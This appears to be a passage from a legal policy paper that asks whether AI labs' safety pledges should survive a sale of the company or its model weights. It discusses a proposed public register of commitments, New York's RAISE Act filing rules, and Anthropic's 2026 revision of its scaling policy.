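The exact wording of a pledge can matter a great deal. In 2024 OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively against parties that meet certain conditions, including not harming the company or taking legal action against it. *OpenAI’s patent pledge* examines whether OpenAI could revoke this pledge, and describes the English High Court's decision in *Moderna v Pfizer/BioNTech* as the first judicial analysis of whether such pledges are enforceable. The database had therefore preserved evidence of pledges for years before a court considered what they meant.

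The database has no legal effect of its own. Patent owners can't register their pledges in it. Its curators and volunteers find the pledges themselves, so they don't claim that it is complete. The database doesn't give constructive notice to a patent buyer who never looks at it, although an entry would help prove what the seller had promised.

Contreras therefore proposed an official register run by a government agency or a non-governmental organisation, and considered three ways to get companies to use it. A voluntary register would probably attract few entries. When standards bodies let patent owners disclose their licensing terms voluntarily, the Internet Engineering Task Force received hundreds of disclosures, but the IEEE and ETSI received only a handful. A compulsory register would need a well-funded agency and clear rules about which promises counted. He preferred a voluntary register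 with a government incentive, such as protection from antitrust claims that a company had deceived others about its patents.

The register would date each entry and preserve its wording. A company could file a change or withdrawal, but every earlier version would stay public. Contreras also suggested, in a footnote, that Congress could require anyone who acquires a patent to honour the pledges already on the register. AI commitments would need a similar rule, since knowing about a commitment doesn't by itself bind a buyer to it.

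### What New York's section 1428 records

Section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act is the closest thing to such a register in AI law. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that California's law has no equivalent filing.

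The statute, as the New York State Senate publishes it, requires the developer to give its names, addresses and contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. If the company is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more. Going public could therefore remove most investors from the filing. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred".

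The filing is more useful for tracing share purchases than models. If Lab A is privately held and C buys 10% of its shares, Lab A has to list C. If B buys the weights, Lab A has to renew its statement, but the statute doesn't require it to identify the model or name B. B doesn't have to file if it isn't a large frontier developer. If Lab A sells its only model and leaves the business, it might reasonably argue that it no longer needs a current statement.

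Nothing in section 1428 requires Lab A to list its commitments or the people entitled to enforce them. Turning the filing into a register of commitments would require several additions:

- the name and version of each model
- the full text of each commitment, its date and its benefit holder
- the name of anyone who acquires the weights, and the date
- a duty on that new holder to file
- a public search facility
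- a rule that a recorded commitment binds later holders.

The office might be able to add some of this information by regulation. It decides what the disclosure statement contains, and section 1429 lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers submit their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. But the power to collect more information about developers doesn't let the office create a new property right or bind a buyer outside the statute. Only the legislature could do that. It may have an opportunity in a proposed second version of the law, which would include independent audits and possible limits on computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*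 (2026).

The penalty would also need to change. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Even with the attorney general's penalties added, that is small compared with the price of a frontier model. A buyer would have a much stronger reason to record its purchase if an earlier commitment could take priority over an unrecorded purchase, as under a race-notice statute.

### Designing a register of commitments

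A workable register would need more than one index. Company names can mislead, as with xAI and SpaceX, and a model's digital fingerprint no longer matches once the weights change. The register could give each model a permanent number and link it to its owners and to any models made from it. If Lab A's model is number 417 and D fine-tunes it, D's version could be number 417-1. A search for either number would bring up both models, along with Lab A's release pledge.

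Pledges about future models would be filed under the company's name until those models existed. Article 9 is a precedent because it lets one filing cover property that a borrower acquires later. Each time Lab A finished a model above the stated threshold, it would add the model's number to the existing entry. The computing pledge would stay under the company's name, where someone buying Lab A's shares could find it, but it would not bind someone buying only the weights.

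**Who may record.** Lab A and T should both have to sign a binding entry. Otherwise, a rival could file a false claim against Lab A's model the day before a sale. People have abused Article 9 filings in this way, filing bogus claims against public officials they dislike. T's signature would also show that somebody had agreed to enforce the commitment, as with a conservation easement. Watchdogs could send copies of joint pledges and blog posts to a separate section with no legal effect.

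Contreras's proposed registry would let patent owners describe their pledges in their own words and add a category for searching. A binding AI register would need a stricter form so that entries are easier to check. The form should identify the model, the forbidden act, the danger threshold and its test, the end date, and the person who can approve changes. Lab A's entry might read "No holder of model 417 will publish its weights until the named evaluator has approved the safeguards." The register should store the full text instead of a link to a page that Lab A can edit.

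A statute would have to provide that a recorded commitment binds anyone who later acquires ownership or control of the model, even if the benefit holder owns no nearby property and has no privity with the new holder. A race-notice rule seems best because B would have to record its purchase to be sure of protection against an earlier, unrecorded commitment. The next buyer could then see from that entry where the weights had gone. Online filing takes minutes, so T wouldn't need the three months that patent law allows for recording.

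With such a register, T would record the commitment on 1 March, the day T received it. B's lawyers would find the entry before the sale, and B could accept the commitment, ask T to release it or offer a lower price. If T forgot to record before the sale and B bought without notice, the law could protect B but still bind companies that bought copies from B after T had recorded. That would reduce what B, an innocent buyer, could get for the weights.

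**Changes and releases.** Lab A could add a stricter safeguard on its own, but weakening one would require T's signature. If the named test became useless in 2028, for example, T and the current owner could record a replacement, and the old text would remain visible. When a commitment ended, T would have to file a release within a fixed period. Article 9 generally gives a lender 20 days to file one after the borrower demands it. Entries could also lapse unless T renewed them. This would remove obsolete entries, but if T missed a deadline, the safeguards on a dangerous model could stop being binding.

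The register's staff would check signatures and required details but would not judge whether a model was safe. T could sue, and the attorney general should be able to as well, in case T ran out of money or lost interest. Contreras stresses that a compulsory register needs an agency that sees it as part of its main work. New York's Department of Financial Services may qualify. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that it was "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". The RAISE Act already lets the department charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and a register could be funded the same way.

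### Objections and replies

Recording an invalid promise doesn't make it valid, just as recording a forged deed doesn't make the buyer the owner. If Lab A's blog post was unenforceable before it went on the register, it remains unenforceable afterwards. A register that listed such posts as binding might make a lab look more committed than it was.

Contreras addresses this problem by sorting patent pledges by purpose. He would usually enforce promises meant to persuade others to invest in a technology, but seldom those made mainly for good publicity. He would also enforce promises made to persuade a regulator to drop an investigation or approve a deal. AI pledges are harder to sort, because a lab may use the same document to attract customers, reassure officials and improve its image. It would be simpler to make the signed entry enforceable whatever the motive. English law already does something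 similar with deeds, which can bind a person who receives nothing in return.

Labs seem likely to respond by promising less, because lawyers who accept a page of good intentions on a website may not let their client sign one sentence that binds every future owner of its model. A short commitment that survives a sale could still be worth more than a long framework that the next owner can rewrite. But the public would lose out if a lab recorded one narrow promise and deleted its other pledges.

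An incentive could help, but the one Contreras suggested for patents, protecting registered companies from deception claims, would be risky here. It would weaken one of the few legal tools that already work against misleading safety promises. A government could instead favor labs with recorded commitments when purchasing, or charge them a smaller share of the regulator's costs. These incentives might not persuade a lab to give up control of a valuable model.

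Copies held abroad are a more serious problem. The American patent register covers the same territory as the patents it records, but model weights work anywhere. The Cape Town Convention of 2001 partly solved this problem for aircraft by creating an international register of claims that courts in dozens of countries recognise. However, a lender can look for a particular plane at an airport, whereas someone may copy a model to a computer that no court can reach. A national register would not stop a thief, but it would still matter to a company that paid $1 billion for weights and wanted American customers.

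Some commitments contain details that nobody should publish, such as the exact test for help with a biological weapon. Article 9 shows how a register can give notice without revealing everything. The public entry could name the model, the parties and the type of commitment, while the office kept the full text sealed. New York already allows developers to redact published safety documents for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential AI safety reports between states, and a similar system might hold sealed commitments. Serious bidders would need a right to read the sealed text before buying, since it would be unfair to bind them to terms they couldn't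 see. The public would still have to trust T or the attorney general to check compliance.

Well-known pledges hardly need a register. One would probably have changed nothing when Google bought DeepMind or Microsoft hired Inflection's team. It would be more useful to a fund bidding at a bankruptcy auction, or to a company buying a small lab whose framework had changed several times. Building a register need not cost much, since Contreras and his colleagues built their database of more than 300 pledges as a university project, but enforcing the entries would be expensive.

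## Should a safety pledge outlive the company that made it?

A binding register would make it harder for a buyer, B, to drop Lab A's pledges. Whether B should have to keep them is a separate question. Some of the people who have worked hardest on safety pledges think rigid ones do harm.

### The case for letting pledges lapse

Safety knowledge changes quickly, so a fixed promise may eventually require the wrong thing. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as updated in July 2026, lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic at first promised to test its models every three months. A year later, it doubled the interval to six months because teams had been running frequent tests instead of better ones.

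Anthropic has found it even harder to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In 2025 it used two thresholds, the lower of which would be met by a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 it replaced both with a single threshold, met by a model that could compress two years of progress into one. It clarified that definition in April and revised it again in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that had bought a lab in 2025 and had to keep that year's wording would now be using a definition that Anthropic had since changed three times.

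Binding successors could also lower a lab's sale value. Suppose B would pay $1 billion for Lab A's weights without the pledges and $800 million with them. The pledges would cost Lab A's founders $200 million, a loss that a rival without pledges would avoid. Founders who expect to sell may therefore promise less. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, offers some evidence for this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. Anthropic could legally rewrite that policy at any time, so a lab would presumably be even more cautious about a promise that bound every later owner.

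B may also have its own, possibly stricter, rules. If Lab A's deed names one biological-weapons test and B runs a broader set, B has to run both or ask permission to drop the weaker one. Karnofsky saw a similar problem inside Anthropic, and rejected the idea of keeping the old policy alongside the new one because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow.

Even a well-designed promise may achieve little if rivals don't make it too. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone gains if all the labs are careful, but a lab that cuts corners while the others don't can take their customers. Anthropic relied on this argument when it made the best-known retreat from a safety pledge so far.

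### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic (2023) based its first policy loosely on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy required stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those protections weren't ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's proposals.

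The promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and it broadened this exception in 2024. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

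Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped the general promise to pause. It turned the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting weights from the best-resourced governments, into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The company kept an unconditional promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, or replace them with measures at least as robust. It also promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

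- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, and Anthropic hasn't matched them.

In return, the company added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and risk reports on its models every three to six months. In April it clarified that it could still choose to pause in other circumstances.

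Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

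Karnofsky was more concerned about the old promise's effect inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have had to pause, perhaps for years, while it developed security that might not be achievable. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A binding promise can therefore make a company's risk assessments less honest, and this could happen to B as easily as to Lab A.

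But Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. He says a public goal made busy teams cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. His account is a better argument for ambitious promises that a company can keep than for making no promises.

### The critics' answer

Many critics accept that the old policy had become unworkable but object that Anthropic had already benefited from it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the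 policy but should still answer for breaking its word. Contract law works similarly, in that a company can often break a contract if it pays for the damage, but money wouldn't undo the release of a dangerous model.

The number of people who relied on the promise is less certain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that people had based career decisions on the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few details of who had promised what to whom. A court would also want those details. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky and Anthropic's chief executive stand to gain financially when the company goes public. That is a reason to weigh the defence carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

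Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were at first critical of the policy but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit it won't pause than to maintain a promise it won't honour, and note that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place. They worry that other labs will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

Anthropic made this change without having been bought, and a new owner could have made the same argument about competitors. If the law had let Anthropic make the change but forbidden a buyer to do so, the buyer would have had to keep a policy that Anthropic itself thought mistaken. A fairer rule would hold B to whatever process Lab A had to follow, with the same approvals and public explanation. B could then change a pledge for a reason that Lab A could also have given, but not merely because it had bought Lab A.

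That rule would protect very little unless Lab A had already given someone else, such as the charity T, a say in changes to the pledge. Otherwise, Lab A could rewrite the pledge alone.

### The case for making pledges last

If a pledge ends with a sale, an owner can escape it by selling, and the models Lab A has promised to hold back may be the most tempting to sell.

If B would pay an extra $200 million for the freedom to release a dangerous model, Lab A's founders have no good claim to that money, because they had promised not to release one. Losing that sum is a fair objection only to the extent that the loss comes from useless paperwork or outdated tests.

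Outsiders may have given Lab A something in return for its pledges. A researcher might have turned down a better-paid job to work there, and can't get those years back if B abandons the safety work. Lawmakers gave the industry considerable freedom when they built their statutes around frameworks that companies wrote themselves. Gallagher reports that, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it. A legal duty to follow the thinner document may not preserve the detailed promises that made self-regulation look acceptable.

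Changing knowledge is mainly a reason to let a pledge's methods change. Most of the nine versions of Anthropic's pledge adjusted tests, definitions and procedures, which a buyer should be able to adjust too. The February revision also weakened what the company promised to achieve. Lab A could, for example, make a lasting promise that nobody will use its weights to get serious help with a biological weapon, but leave the choice of test open.

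The argument about competitors is also stronger for some promises than for others. A lab that pauses training loses ground every week, but it can resume at any time, and a mistaken delay usually costs money. Nobody can take back published weights, so a mistaken release does permanent harm. In its first policy, Anthropic refused to use other companies' models to excuse the dangers of its own, citing the fear of a "race to the bottom".

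Negligence law may preserve some practices even if the pledge itself no longer binds anyone. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that a voluntary practice can become the standard of care once it is common enough. If most leading labs used outside testers, B might be negligent for releasing a model without them, even if Lab A had never promised to use any. But no one could sue until they had suffered harm.

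### How the law ends or adjusts old promises

Property and charity law have long dealt with promises that outlive their makers, and judges have developed several ways to avoid enforcing them blindly.

Under the doctrine of changed conditions, an American court can stop enforcing a covenant if the surroundings have changed so much that the covenant no longer serves its purpose. This test is hard to meet. In *Western Land Co. v. Truskolaski* (1972), a company wanted to build a shopping centre in a part of Reno, Nevada, that a 1941 covenant reserved for family houses. The city had grown several times over and the nearby roads had become busy. Nevada's supreme court still enforced the covenant because it was of real value to the people living there, even though the land would have been worth more with shops on it.

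In England, a tribunal can modify or cancel a restrictive covenant that has become obsolete or, in some cases, that blocks a reasonable use of the land. It can also order compensation. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled against a developer that had knowingly built 13 homes next to a children's hospice in breach of a covenant and then asked for permission, partly because the developer could have put the homes elsewhere on its site.

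By analogy, B could ask a court to lift the release pledge if anyone could already download an equally dangerous model. The prospect of higher profits wouldn't be enough, and B should lose if it had released the model before asking. The main drawback is that a lawsuit can last longer than a model's commercial life, so Lab A's deed should let an independent evaluator decide within, say, 60 days, with appeals going to the courts.

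T could also release B from a promise by signing a document. This is quick, but T might refuse without good reason, demand money, or give in because it depends on B for funding. The deed could require T to agree whenever the evaluator finds that a change wouldn't increase the danger, and forbid T from taking payment for it. If T is a charity, the attorney general can also ask why it gave up a valuable right.

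Courts can redirect a charity's property when its original purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, under a doctrine called *cy pres* ("as near as possible"). In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a donor had left money to campaign against slavery. After abolition, a Massachusetts court let the money be used to help formerly enslaved people. But a more efficient use isn't enough reason to redirect the money. In 1986 a California court refused to let a foundation spend the Buck Trust outside wealthy Marin County, although the foundation argued that the money would do more good in poorer places.

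The doctrine could matter for a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, or for T. It doesn't apply to an ordinary company's pledge, so Lab A would have to write a similar rule into its deed. The rule could require the evaluator to replace an outdated safeguard with the nearest workable one that serves the same purpose.

An expiry date is simpler. Massachusetts, for example, ends most land restrictions after 30 years if they don't state a time limit. An AI pledge might last two years unless the parties renew it. A fixed term suits a promise about budgets or procedures, but if a promise to withhold dangerous weights ends on a fixed date, B can wait for that date. It would be better for that promise to last until the weights are no longer dangerous.

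AI Lab Watch recommends a different kind of condition for measures that would burden a lab and be ineffective if it acted alone. The lab would commit to act if it received assurance that every other frontier lab would do the same, and would explain what assurance it needed. Conditions that depend on other labs' conduct need careful wording when a lab is sold. Suppose Lab A promises to withhold its model unless a competitor releases a similar one without safeguards. If B releases such a model and then buys Lab A, B's own reckless release would free it from the promise. The deed should therefore exclude models released by B or its affiliates from this exception.

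Finally, a pledge can let a successor substitute equally protective measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy let the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve temporary measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the required ones. Allowing substitutes is probably the best approach when a buyer has different rules, but B shouldn't approve its own. Suppose Lab A's filter lets through 20 of 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, and B's lets through five. The evaluator could approve B's filter after checking that the five don't include the most dangerous requests. Until then, B would keep using A's filter.

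### Which of Lab A's pledges deserve to last

The release pledge has the strongest case for outliving the company that made it. The danger passes to B along with the weights, B can comply by not publishing them, and a wrongful release can't be undone. B should be free to use better safeguards or a better test if the evaluator approves. The pledge should end only when the evaluator finds that publishing the model would no longer add serious danger, however long that takes.

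The testing pledge should last for the models B buys and for any dangerous models it makes from them, as an old privacy policy still covers the data collected under it. The case is weaker for models that B trains from scratch, because B may have its own testers and methods. For those, a two-year term would give customers and staff time to decide whether they trust B. The term could end early if B adopted outside testing that is at least as independent, or if a statute required such testing.

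The computing pledge shouldn't survive as a fixed share. Spending a fifth of B's computing power on safety research doesn't guarantee any particular protection, and after a merger that share could be ten times as much computing as Lab A had in mind. Other safety work might also do more good with the same money. The researchers who joined Lab A because of the pledge are the most likely to lose out. B could keep their computing at its old level for a year so they can finish their projects or find other jobs. Lab A should also state in the pledge that the commitment will end this way, so researchers know before they accept a job there.
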